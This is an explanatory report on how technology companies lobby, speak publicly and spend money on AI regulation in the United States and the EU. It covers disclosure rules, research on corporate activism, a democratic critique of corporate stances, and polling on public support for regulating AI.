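# How technology companies speak, lobby and spend on AI regulation

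## The ways companies speak on AI regulation

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence help shape the laws that govern it. Their executives give interviews and testify to lawmakers, their lobbyists meet officials, their trade associations write letters about bills, and the companies spend money on elections. In the United States, they do this in Congress, federal agencies and state capitals, of which California's is the most important for AI. In Europe, they do much of it in Brussels, where the European Union makes law for its member countries.

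Corporate social voice means a company's public statements and actions on public policy, in its own name or through its chief executive. The phrase is descriptive and has no settled academic meaning. It strictly excludes private lobbying and anonymous giving, but an account of the public voice has to include them because a company can ask for one thing in a speech and another in a closed meeting.

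Researchers use several other terms for related ideas, of which corporate sociopolitical activism is the most exact. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier definition of it: a firm's "public demonstration (statements or actions) of support or opposition" on one side of a partisan issue. The paper calls each recorded instance a stance and counts those taken by either the company or its chief executive. The Akademische Gesellschaft (2022), a German body that studies corporate communication, treats corporate social advocacy as another name for corporate activism and separates both from corporate social responsibility, which normally leaves politics out. CEO activism refers only to activism by chief executives. According to Bojanic (2023), in *The positioning of CEOs as advocates and activists for societal change*, these labels mostly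 describe the same conduct, and scholars disagree even about whether advocacy differs from activism as speaking differs from acting or as safe causes differ from divisive ones.

None of the terms fits AI regulation well. Scholars devised them for issues not closely tied to a firm's business, such as abortion or gun control, whereas a law on AI models directly affects the product an AI developer sells. Findings about corporate activism therefore apply only partly to AI regulation.

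### The companies and their associations

A few companies come up often in debates over AI regulation. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google develops the Gemini models and runs search, advertising and cloud businesses. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models and has released many of them for anyone to download. Microsoft sells AI through its software and cloud services and is a major investor in OpenAI. Amazon runs a very large cloud business and has invested in Anthropic. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that has funded many start-ups affected by AI laws.

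Laws often single out frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though the exact definition varies by law.

The trade association TechNet represents technology companies in Washington and the state capitals. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counts Amazon, Google and Meta among its members. The US Chamber of Commerce lobbies for businesses of every kind, and DigitalEurope represents the technology industry in Brussels.

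### Statements, pledges and public comments

Executives' public statements, including interviews, essays, social media posts and testimony to legislative committees, are the easiest to find. Companies have no general duty to report them to a lobbying regulator. An outsider cannot tell from a statement alone whether the company's lobbyists are asking for the same thing, or whether the executive is speaking for the firm or giving a personal view.

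A voluntary commitment is a public pledge that no law enforces, such as a promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release. The company chooses the wording and usually decides what counts as keeping the promise. The test records that would show whether the company kept it stay private unless the company publishes them or a later law requires it to.

Public comments get far less attention but are often more useful as evidence. When a US federal agency plans a rule or wants advice, it normally publishes a notice inviting comments and posts the replies online. A company's comment is long, specific, signed and dated, and it often includes the exact wording the company wants. But commenters do not generally have to disclose who funded the research they cite, or whether several of them worked from the same draft. The European Commission holds similar consultations, and the EU's public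 register of lobbyists links to contributions that registered organisations have agreed to publish.

### Registered positions on bills

A registered position is the formal label that a company or group gives its view of a bill. In California, organisations state their position in a letter to the committee hearing the bill, and committee staff list supporters and opponents in an analysis that lawmakers read before they vote. California's *Senate Bill No. 459* (2022), on lobbying disclosure, lists the usual labels: "support", "oppose", "support if amended", "oppose unless amended", and several kinds of "neutral".

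"Support if amended" and "oppose unless amended" can describe the same list of demands, but committees treat the two labels differently. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee hears AI bills in the Senate. Under its *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026), staff count "oppose unless amended" letters as opposition, while they read "support if amended" letters and keep them on file but leave them off the list. The California Senate Human Services Committee notes neither. A company that wants changes can therefore appear as an opponent in one analysis and be missing from another, and its absence from a list does not prove that it said nothing about the bill. A listed position may also be out of date, because the Senate privacy committee keeps listing a company's old position until the company sends a new letter.

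The letters, which contain the reasoning and the requested amendments, are public records, but the public can rarely read them in time. Legislators see them in an online portal, while everyone else has to ask staff for them bill by bill. CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that covers the state government, asked the Assembly for the letters received between January 1 and February 10. It got them in May, when many of the bills had changed, moved on or died. Two bills in 2026 would have put the letters online, as at least ten other state legislatures do, but neither got a hearing.

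California also requires lobbying reports every quarter. Under *§ 86116* of the California Government Code, employers of lobbyists must report what they paid and describe their "specific lobbying interests", but they need not state a position. The state defines lobbyists narrowly. According to the *Lobbying Manual* of California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), an employee qualifies by spending at least a third of their paid time in a month communicating directly with officials. Time spent preparing does not count towards the third.

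### Federal lobbying and trade associations

Lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers or officials to influence a decision. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers it at the federal level, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains the rules. A person counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over any three months, spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying, including preparation. An outside firm must register for a client once it earns more than $3,500 from that client's lobbying in a quarter, and a company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

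Registered companies and lobbying firms file a report every quarter, due 20 days after the quarter ends. They list their lobbying spending or income to the nearest $10,000, the issues and bill numbers, the names of their lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. They do not have to name the officials they met or state what they asked for, so a filing can show that a company lobbied the Senate on an AI bill without showing whether it wanted the bill passed, killed or rewritten.

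Companies' lists of lobbyists mostly leave out chief executives. The House guidance gives the example of a defence contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to discuss a contract with an official. He spends too little of his time lobbying to qualify as a lobbyist, so the company does not report his name, but it does add his plane ticket and a share of his salary to its lobbying total.

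Some companies calculate their lobbying totals under the act's own definitions and others under the tax code's, which require them to include lobbying of state officials and campaigns to rouse the public. Two companies' totals may therefore cover different activities. Companies must also count their payments to outside lobbying firms and the part of their association dues spent on lobbying, so adding together the reports of a company, its hired firms and its associations counts some of the money twice.

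GAO, Congress's audit office, checked the reliability of lobbying filings by sampling 101 quarterly reports for its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). It estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports, and all of their named lobbyists for 80 percent. About 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' previous government jobs. These results are fairly good for the people who file, but the law does not require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered or to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place. The US attorney's office in Washington enforces the law. In February 2026 it had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals on the task, with prosecutors joining as needed, and its officials told GAO that this was enough.

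Trade associations are funded by their member companies and lobby in their own name. Federal filings list the association as the client, and it has to name a member only if that member both contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in directing it. In one of the House's examples, an association does not have to name a member that pays $30,000 a month towards its lobbying, attends its annual meeting and gives it a list of legislative priorities. Many associations publish their membership anyway, but the lists don't show which companies pushed for a particular letter and which would have preferred not to send it.

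### The EU Transparency Register

Joining the EU Transparency Register is formally voluntary, but according to the register's *Guidelines*, unregistered organisations cannot meet European Commissioners or their private offices, or speak at public hearings of the European Parliament's committees. Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, has counted more than 17,000 registered organisations.

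The register covers more than the American law. It includes position papers, open letters, commissioned research, opinion polls and advertising campaigns meant to influence EU policy, with no minimum amount of staff time. Companies declare their yearly costs as a range, list the associations they belong to and name the consultancies they hire. They estimate the costs themselves for their last closed financial year, so the figures can be well out of date by the time a law passes.

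Europe also discloses more about who met whom. According to the European Commission's *Transparency register* page, Commissioners, their private offices and the Commission's managers publish information on their meetings with lobbyists, including minutes. Under the register's rules, lobbying does not include unplanned encounters or replies to an official's specific request for facts or expertise. Each national government, which must also agree to most EU laws, decides what to disclose about the companies that lobby it at home.

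### Advertising and election money

Issue advertising urges the public to support or resist a measure without asking for a vote for or against a candidate. The advertisements are public, but their sponsor may be a coalition whose name does not identify its funders. Under the federal act's own accounting method, a company that plans such a campaign as part of its lobbying reports the cost of the planning but not the fees for running the advertisements, which are often larger. California's Senate Bill No. 459 would go further by requiring advertisers to name the payer on the advertisement itself. Anyone spending $5,000 or more in a quarter would also have to report the spending within 72 hours, along with the advertisement's position on the bill it addresses. These rules would not take effect until a year after the state certifies a new online filing system.

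Election money is the least direct channel. Companies may not use their own funds to give to federal candidates, but they may give to super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. AI companies and investors began using super PACs on a large scale in 2025. Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, though a donation made shortly before an election may become public only afterward.

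Other money passes through nonprofits. A "social welfare" group organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may spend on politics as long as politics is not its main purpose, and it generally does not have to disclose its donors to the public. If the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and the original donor can stay unknown.

### Preemption

Much American lobbying on AI concerns whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. Congress can preempt state laws, meaning that a federal law overrides them. It can set a national minimum and let states go further, set a standard that states may not exceed, or bar states from regulating a subject while putting few or no federal rules in place. A company that calls for "a federal framework" could mean any of these, though its obligations would be very different under each. Its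 position is clearer if it also explains what would happen to state laws already in force.

### One bill from draft to signature

Suppose a member of the California Assembly wants frontier developers to publish the results of their safety tests. Her staff circulate a draft bill in January of an election year. Lobbyists for two developers and a trade association suggest raising the size threshold so that the bill would cover fewer companies, and she agrees. The lobbyists' employers will report their spending in April, but the reports won't link it to the threshold. She introduces the bill in February. One chief executive praises its aims in an interview, and another argues that a voluntary commitment makes it unnecessary.

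The bill's first hearing is before the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, on a Tuesday. The author's amendments are due at noon on the Friday 11 days earlier, and position letters are due at noon on the Tuesday one week before the hearing. Bargaining over those amendments therefore has to finish before the letters are due, and the text may already have changed to suit some of the companies by the time the analysis lists them as for or against. One developer has written "oppose unless amended". When the bill reaches the Senate, the developer has won most of what it wanted and writes "support if amended". As a result, the analysis no longer lists it.

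In August, shortly before the floor votes, a coalition runs advertisements warning that the bill will drive start-ups out of the state. The bill passes, and the companies write to and call the governor's office. The governor signs it at the end of September. Lobbying reports for July to September are due on October 31, according to the FPPC's *Quarterly Disclosure Reports*, so the public learns what companies spent during those weeks about a month after the signing.

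Companies can continue to fight a state law after it is signed. If the law tells a state agency to write detailed rules, the companies send public comments on the draft. In Washington, their lobbyists can press for a federal bill that would preempt the law, and their filings will list the bill's number but not which side they took. If the legislator who wrote the law later runs for Congress, a super PAC with AI donors can pay for advertisements against her on an unrelated subject.

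## Why companies take public positions

A company that wants to change a bill can send lobbyists and say nothing in public. Speaking out is riskier, because customers, employees and politicians who disagree will hear it too. *Strategic CEO Activism in Polarized Markets* (Gangopadhyay and Homroy, 2025) suggests two motives for chief executives who speak out anyway. They may want to show where they stand ideologically, or they may expect a commercial advantage because the people their firm depends on care about the issue. A third possible motive, influencing the law itself, matters most in judging what AI companies say about AI regulation.

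### A record of 9,917 stances

The broadest evidence on these motives comes from a dataset that Conway and colleagues released in November 2026. It covers 836 companies that belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies, at any point between January 2008 and June 2025. The researchers compared the Democratic and Republican platforms and picked nine issues on which the parties disagree. These issues, which do not include AI, are climate change, LGBTQ rights, gender, race, the minimum wage, immigration, abortion, guns and voting rights.

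The researchers began with 74,222 articles and press releases that mentioned both a company and one of the issues. Grouping reports of the same story left about 52,000. They then used a language model to classify whether each one described a stance. They designed this first pass to miss as few stances as possible, so it let in many false positives. Later passes removed duplicates and articles in which the company or the issue was incidental, leaving 9,917 stances.

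Conway and colleagues also checked 200 randomly chosen stances and judged that seven, or 3.5 percent, were not stances. To look for omissions, they asked ChatGPT to list 35 prominent stances and found 32 of them in their data. They also used a list that other researchers had compiled by hand, which had 33 events involving companies and issues in the sample. The dataset contained only 19 of these, or 58 percent. All 14 missing events were joint statements that the news database had linked to only some of the signatories. Conway and colleagues estimate that they miss about 9 percent of all stances. That matches the share missing from ChatGPT's list, but prominent stances are probably easier to find, so the true figure may well be higher. Missing joint statements would matter more in a study of AI, because AI companies often make pledges jointly.

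The average company took about 0.5 stances a year until 2018. The rate rose to about two in 2021 and fell to 0.7 by 2024. Climate change accounted for 63 percent of the stances, and race, gender and LGBTQ rights for another 30 percent. Nearly all the stances were liberal, with the share ranging from 86 percent on the minimum wage to more than 98 percent on climate. Companies with more than 100,000 employees took 2.6 stances a year, compared with 0.3 for those with fewer than 10,000. A quarter of the companies never took a stance. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft were among the ten most active, so some of the main companies in the AI debate already had long experience of speaking publicly on other subjects.

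### Stances, lobbying and the news

Conway and colleagues found that companies that lobby more take only slightly more public stances, which suggests that stances are not simply another way to influence laws. Allowing for industry and company size, a 10 percent increase in lobbying spending went with a 3.1 percent increase in political donations but only a 0.7 percent increase in stances. They found no measurable link between stances and donations.

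Corporate donations rise before elections, and lobbying is heaviest in the middle of a presidential term, when officials make most policy. Public stances instead follow the news. Across the nine issues, the researchers identified 40 spikes in news coverage and 38 in Google searches, and compared each issue that spiked with the others over the same months. Stances on an issue jumped in the month of the spike and then tailed off. The researchers found no such increase after 899 campaigns by advocacy groups against 357 of the companies.

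Companies also rarely cited self-interest. In 73 percent of stances, a company publicised something it had done or planned to do in its own operations, such as a hiring programme or a wage increase. In another 24 percent, it took a position or gave money to a cause without mentioning a business reason. The remaining 3 percent backed a policy by citing the company's interests. Conway and colleagues conclude that companies take most stances to contribute to a wider public debate, not to shape the rules for their own business.

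That conclusion is stronger on timing than on motive. The language model recorded a business reason only if the article stated one, and it put any change to a company's operations in the first group even if the company gave a commercial reason for it. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that a stance can benefit shareholders without the company saying so. Utilities took more stances than any other industry, and a utility that announces an investment in clean power may also profit from a climate policy that it leaves out of its press release.

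### Customers, staff and boards

Chief executives personally took only 6 percent of the stances, and most of the rest were press releases in the company's name. The chief executives' share was 19 percent on the minimum wage, immigration, abortion and guns, where companies were less united.

Customers seem to matter a lot. After adjusting for company size, companies that sell to consumers took 0.24 more stances a year than companies that sell to other businesses, a difference of about 40 percent of the average. For about 137 companies, customers' politics could also be estimated from the other accounts that the companies' Twitter followers followed. A company whose customers were 10 percentage points more Democratic took 0.22 more liberal stances a year on issues other than climate. The same difference among employees was associated with 0.021 more stances, and among board members with 0.009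 more.

These comparisons cannot show who influenced whom, since people may choose to work for companies whose politics they already share. When the researchers followed the same companies over time, most of the links weakened and lost statistical significance, but companies still took more liberal stances when their boards became more Democratic. When a company gained a Democrat among its top executives, it took 0.34 more liberal stances that year, though the effect had faded a year later and the estimate rests on only 65 appointments. Leaders therefore seem to have some influence of their own, while the link with employees may come largely from people choosing companies that share their politics.

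### Why AI regulation may be different

A company's statements on AI regulation may resemble lobbying more than its statements on abortion do, for two reasons. First, a testing requirement in an AI law may delay a developer's products, and a size threshold may cover the developer but exempt its rivals. Second, the developer's lobbyists are probably working on the same bill when its chief executive speaks about it, and the company can plan the lobbying and the public statements together. An AI company may also want to impress customers or recruit researchers who care about safety, and some statements are bound to be replies to journalists because AI is in the news so often.

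Conway and colleagues' methods suggest how to test whether companies' statements about AI work like lobbying. If they do, the statements should cluster around hearings, amendment deadlines and votes, including those that got little press coverage. Companies would also be likely to speak more about AI regulation when they spend more on lobbying about it, and to favour the versions of a bill that cost them least relative to their competitors, whatever reasons they give.

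To test this, researchers would need a dated record of what each company said about each bill, matched to its registered positions, the amendments it asked for and its lobbying reports. California's position letters would be a better starting point than federal reports, which don't give a company's position. The sample would also have to include privately held developers, which an index of listed companies leaves out. A first test could use the existing data. Climate policy is central to an oil company's business but not to a software company's, so researchers could check whether the oil company's climate stances follow its lobbying more closely than the software company's do.

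### What investors do

Research on whether speaking out helps or hurts a company also deals mostly with issues outside the company's business. *How Corporate Activism Affects Firm Value* (Bhagwat, Warren and colleagues, 2020) reports that a company's shares fall on average when it takes a side on a partisan issue. According to *The Price of Taking a Stance* (Ober, 2020), the researchers studied 293 cases of activism by 149 American firms between January 2011 and October 2016. They asked 1,406 people to rate how liberal or conservative each action was, and another 375 to judge the politics of each company's typical customers. They estimated employees' politics from donation records, and lawmakers' politics from the make-up of the legislature in the company's home state.

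They then measured how the share price moved in the five days around the event, compared with what the market would predict. Shares lost 2.45 percent when the stance clashed with these groups' views and gained 0.71 percent when it matched them. Sales followed a similar pattern, falling 4 percent after stances that clashed strongly with all three groups. Lawmakers can also punish a company directly, as Georgia did when it withdrew a $40 million tax break from Delta after the airline ended a discount for members of the National Rifle Association.

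Bhagwat and colleagues found that investors reacted worse when the company acted instead of just making a statement, when the chief executive delivered the message, when the company gave purely moral reasons, and when it acted alone. They argue that each of these suggests a deeper commitment to activism, which could divert money and attention from making profits. An AI company that comments on an AI bill has an obvious business reason and often has allies, so its investors have less cause to worry.

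By contrast, *CEO Activism and Firm Value* (Mkrtchyan, Sandvik and Zhu, 2021) found that the market responded positively on average when chief executives of S&P 500 companies spoke on social and political issues. The study used news articles and tweets to identify statements made between 2010 and 2019, and excluded utilities and financial firms. For statements about diversity, the median gain was between 0.13 and 0.30 percent over three to seven days, while statements about the environment had no significant effect.

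The two studies' results may differ because they cover different events. Bhagwat and colleagues chose divisive issues and included actions such as removing products from sale, whereas Mkrtchyan and colleagues studied chief executives' statements and included milder subjects such as education. In both studies, companies chose when to speak and presumably did so more often when they expected a good reception, so neither average shows what would happen to a company that spoke out under pressure.

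### What employees and customers do

*The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (Burbano, 2021) used a preregistered, two-phase field experiment on an online labour platform to measure how an employer's stance on a political issue affected workers' motivation. Workers who disagreed with the stance became less motivated, while those who agreed showed no statistically significant gain. On this evidence, an employer whose staff are evenly split would lower their overall motivation by taking a stance. However, online workers have a much looser tie to an employer than permanent staff do, and may care less about its politics or find it easier to stop trying.

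Mkrtchyan and colleagues asked a different question and got a more favourable result. In their experiment, people playing job-seekers were more likely to accept an offer from a company whose chief executive regularly spoke out than from one whose chief executive avoided doing so. People playing customers did not change their choices. People may like the idea of an outspoken employer until they hear a position they dislike.

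The best-known evidence on customers comes from Toffel and Chatterji's *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism* (2019). One of their experiments concerned Indiana's 2015 religious freedom law, which critics said would allow businesses to turn away gay customers. According to Quartz's *When Tim Cook speaks out on social issues, it helps his cause*, 50 percent of respondents who read a neutral statement about the law supported it, compared with 40 percent of those who learned that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, opposed it. Respondents who learned of Cook's position were also more likely to say they would buy Apple products. The ten-point difference is large, but the experiment measured answers given straight after reading a short text, and what people say they will buy only weakly predicts what they actually buy.

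Evidence from real stores suggests the effect can be brief. Hou and Poliquin studied companies whose chief executives called on Congress to act on gun violence after mass shootings in August 2019. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, visits to those companies' stores fell more in Republican counties than elsewhere for four weeks and then recovered.

People may react more strongly to a company's position when an alternative is right in front of them. *Values and visibility* (2026) showed 1,198 consumers information about coffee, either alone or with a chief executive's statement supporting gun rights. According to the Darden School of Business' *How CEO Activism Influences Consumer Choices*, people who wanted stricter gun laws would have needed a price cut of about 75 percent to choose the coffee with the statement, and people who wanted looser laws would have needed a cut of about 83 percent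 to choose the coffee without it. Switching coffee is easy, but a business that has built its software around one company's AI model would find it much harder to leave over a statement about regulation.

These studies all deal with rewards and penalties for the company. Much less research covers whether stances change policy. *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism*, by Poliquin and Hou, notes that earlier work had mostly neglected the effects on policymakers. The two warn in a summary that chief executives who speak up are not necessarily effective.

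### Arnold's democratic case against corporate activism

A company's public stance may be bad for democracy even if it recovers its cost. Arnold (2025) argues in *The Democratic Case Against Corporate Activism* that companies should generally stay out of divisive issues, whichever side they would take and even when they are right.

Arnold argues that important matters of common concern belong on the democratic agenda, and that these include the issues companies speak out on, such as race, abortion and climate. He thinks limiting democracy to elections, as some people would, is too narrow. If everyone has an equal vote in choosing a legislator who then obeys a few billionaires, the result is still undemocratic.

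Next, he holds that citizens should settle anything on that agenda through a process that gives each of them an equal opportunity for political influence, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. People may have more influence because they are charming or energetic, but not because they are rich. For readers who find this too strict, Arnold offers a weaker version from the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings, under which a process is objectionable only when its outcomes respond overwhelmingly to the preferences of the rich. On either version, citizens should decide the issues that companies speak about through a broadly equal process.

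The final premise is that a company's participation makes this process unequal. Advertising, a famous brand and employees who have to listen give a company a "megaphone" that ordinary citizens can't match. It may also have a "veto button". After Indiana passed its religious freedom law, several companies threatened to reduce their business in the state, and one of them, Angie's List, cancelled a $40 million expansion. Legislators revised the law about a week later. Arnold concludes that corporate activism violates democratic norms.

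The final premise is the easiest to dispute. Arnold's wording covers even a small brewery's post about abortion, which hardly outweighs the influence of voters. Newspapers, trade unions and large charities also have more influence on public debate than individuals do, so either they undermine democracy too or the problem with companies is something other than their influence. Saunders-Hastings's weaker standard would exclude the brewery but still cover a company with hundreds of millions of users.

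Arnold argues against the defence that companies only amplify public opinion by repeating what their customers think. He says their influence would still be unequal, and that they repeat only the progressive part of public opinion, although more Americans call themselves conservative than progressive. Conway and colleagues' figures support his claim that the stances are one-sided. They also show that companies with more Democratic customers take more liberal stances on most issues, so customer demand probably explains part of the pattern.

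Another reply is that companies on different sides could balance each other, much as James Madison hoped rival factions would. Arnold answers that ordinary citizens would still lack an equal say, and that people would encounter even more politics while shopping or working. He would still allow a company to speak against a serious injustice if its voice could make a difference, and to threaten a boycott if the injustice is truly severe. A law that takes away voting rights might qualify, because opposing it could help democracy more than the company's intervention harms it.

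### The case for letting companies speak

Arnold quotes the business scholar Rebecca Henderson, a prominent opponent of his view, who considers the pressure on Indiana a success and wants companies to defend public institutions in the same way elsewhere. Proponents of corporate political responsibility make a more modest demand. They assume that companies will keep influencing policy, and want them to do it openly and to keep their lobbying consistent with the values they advertise. This would expose contradictions between a company's speeches and its lobbying, but it would not reduce the inequality that Arnold objects to, because an open and consistent company can still drown out everyone else.

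The argument that companies inform lawmakers is a stronger reply when a policy concerns their own industry. Conway and colleagues observe that lobbying and donations serve companies' private interests but also convey private information about the costs and benefits of policies. An AI developer knows what its safety tests cost, how long they take and which of a bill's requirements its engineers could meet. Lawmakers who never hear from it may write an expensive and useless rule. The same company has no special knowledge to offer on abortion or voting rights.

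A company with a stake in regulation can exaggerate its costs and keep quiet about its test failures when it gives lawmakers information. Lawmakers can partly correct for this by questioning several companies and outside experts, but not if only the companies have the data.

### Whether Arnold's argument reaches AI regulation

Arnold has culture-war issues in mind, but most of his premises also apply to AI regulation. The safety of a widely used technology is an important matter of common concern, and he explicitly puts economic questions such as taxes and infrastructure on the democratic agenda. Large AI companies have the resources that he worries about. He models his veto argument on an older socialist complaint, which he finds persuasive, that companies can block economic policies by threatening to move their money elsewhere. An AI company does much the same when it threatens to withdraw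 its product or investment from a place because of a proposed law.

His other complaints apply less well. He objects that companies all push in the same political direction, but AI companies can have opposing interests in the same bill. He also objects to politics spreading into everyday life, but a technical comment on a reporting threshold hardly contributes to that.

The main difference is that lawmakers lose little when a soft-drink maker says nothing about policing, but may lose facts they can't get elsewhere when an AI developer says nothing about a bill on AI testing. The developer, which the law would bind, also loses its chance to object. Arnold accepts that democratic equality can sometimes give way to other values, so his argument allows for a company answering officials' questions and publishing its evidence. It gives much less support to an advertising campaign against the same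 bill, or a threat to leave the state if the bill passes.

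## What the public expects of companies on AI

Arnold addresses whether companies ought to influence public policy, and surveys can show whether people want them to. Americans split almost evenly on whether businesses should take public stances, but large majorities want stricter rules for AI, and few would leave those rules to the companies that build it.

### Whether businesses should take a stance

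Since 2022, Bentley University in Massachusetts and the polling company Gallup have asked American adults each year whether "businesses, in general, should take a public stance on current events". According to Bentley-Gallup (2025), support fell for two years, then rose 13 points in 2025. Gallup (2026) found that it slipped to 47 percent in May 2026. The surveys also measure how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

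| Year | Businesses should take a public stance | Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48% | – |
| 2023 | 41% | 21% |
| 2024 | 38% | 23% |
| 2025 | 51% | 31% |
| 2026 | 47% | 27% |

The survey sampled 5,458 people in 2023 (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report*), 5,835 in 2024 (Bentley University, 2024), 3,007 in 2025 and 3,270 in 2026. The four-point fall in support between 2025 and 2026 is about the most that chance would normally produce with samples of that size, so support may have barely changed. The 13-point rise between 2024 and 2025 is far too large to be chance.

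Democrats account for much of the earlier fall. In 2022, three-quarters of them wanted businesses to take a stance, but that share dropped by 22 points in two years. The 2025 rise was broader, with gains of at least 10 points in most groups, though only a third of Republicans were in favor.

Answers also depend heavily on the topic. In 2023, 55 percent wanted businesses to speak out about climate change but only 19 percent wanted to hear their views on political candidates. In 2025, 58 percent wanted to hear from them on free speech and 33 percent on international conflicts. The general question therefore gives only a rough idea of how people would feel about an AI company backing or opposing an AI bill.

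The public seems keener on companies speaking out in another survey. The polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,202 adults in March 2026 how businesses should respond to major policy shifts, for the Public Affairs Council's *Corporate Engagement in a New Policy Era* (2026). Forty percent said businesses have a responsibility to speak out against shifts they oppose for ethical reasons, 25 percent said businesses should stay politically neutral, 16 percent said they should support the administration even if they have ethical objections, and 19 percent weren't sure.

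The answer choices partly explain the low figure for neutrality. When Bentley and Gallup ask for a yes or no, about half of respondents say no. Morning Consult offered two options for taking a side and one for staying out, and it included an ethical reason for speaking out. It also asked in more detail about five policy areas, none of them AI.

The council is an association for public affairs professionals, whose jobs depend on companies engaging with policy, and it has more than 750 member companies and associations. Forty-three percent of Americans called it appropriate for companies to speak out against federal policies, 30 percent called it overreach and the rest weren't sure. Although fewer than half said it was appropriate, Horsley (2026), a vice president of the council, writes in *Americans Expect Companies to Engage* that Americans largely view companies' engagement with policy as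 appropriate. Only 38 percent trusted businesses to act in the public's interest during major policy changes, while 46 percent did not.

In April, the Public Affairs Council headed one part of its report "Opposing the Trump Administration Is Not Too Risky". By May it had softened the heading to "Engagement on Policy May Carry Less Risk than Businesses Think", although the main figures were the same.

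### Trust in the companies that use and build AI

Bentley and Gallup ask Americans, "how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Overall trust fell slightly in 2026, from 31 to 27 percent, but the drop was steep among young adults. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), trust among people aged 18 to 29 fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Republicans remained the most trusting party, though trust among them also fell, from 41 to 35 percent.

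The question covers every kind of business, including a bank that uses AI to assess loans, so it does not directly measure trust in AI developers. However, surveys about developers give similar results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. About six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published in September, reports that only 24 percent of respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none.

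People don't trust the government much more. In the Pew survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In it, 39 percent said they could trust neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than chose either party.

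### Support for regulation

Even so, most Americans want the government to do more. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66 percent wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, while 12 percent wanted less.

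Majorities of voters in both parties support stricter government regulation of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in early October, support was 80 percent among Democrats and 61 percent among Republicans, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development, according to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

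AP-NORC found that 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Pew's February figures were similar, at 63 and 2 percent. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. The International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 84 percent of voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to American workers. A law on safety testing could be popular without addressing the threat to jobs.

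These polls measure how many people favour regulation better than how much they care about it. A politician could disappoint most voters on AI and lose few votes, because other issues matter more to them. Navigator Research notes that Americans want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but behind issues such as inflation and the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, told reporters that AI was not most Americans' chief concern.

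### How wording changes the answers

Poll results on preemption depend greatly on how the questions are worded. Two groups on opposite sides of the issue commissioned polls in the same week of November 2025, while supporters of preemption in Congress were trying to block state AI laws. For TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), Morning Consult asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between a single national policy on AI development and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". Voters had no "don't know" option, and 71 percent chose the national policy. Morning Consult then asked them about China, start-ups and the more than 1,000 AI bills in the states, and nearly all of these questions included arguments for a national standard. When voters were asked to choose again, 75 percent picked the national policy.

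The advocacy group Demand Progress, which opposes preemption, got a very different result by asking what would happen to state laws. In its *National AI Toplines* (2025), 34 percent of likely voters wanted a single national standard that states could not add to, while 53 percent preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed. This poll had its own slant, because the question came after several others that described preemption as a Republican policy. Only 1,529 of the 2,257 respondents answered the question.

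The two results are compatible. Many people dislike the idea of 50 separate sets of rules but would accept a national minimum with some state additions, an option TechNet's main question did not offer. In TechNet's poll, 70 percent agreed that national standards were crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". The poll is evidence that voters want a national standard, but not that they want Congress to bar state laws.

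Leaving out a middle option can also have a large effect on a poll's results. Demand Progress found that 78 percent thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. In the Public Affairs Council's poll, only 26 percent thought businesses in general had too much influence over policy. Part of the gap is probably because one poll asked about technology companies and the other about all businesses. But the council also let people say that businesses had the right amount of influence, and 29 percent did. Demand Progress offered only "too much", "not enough" and "not sure".

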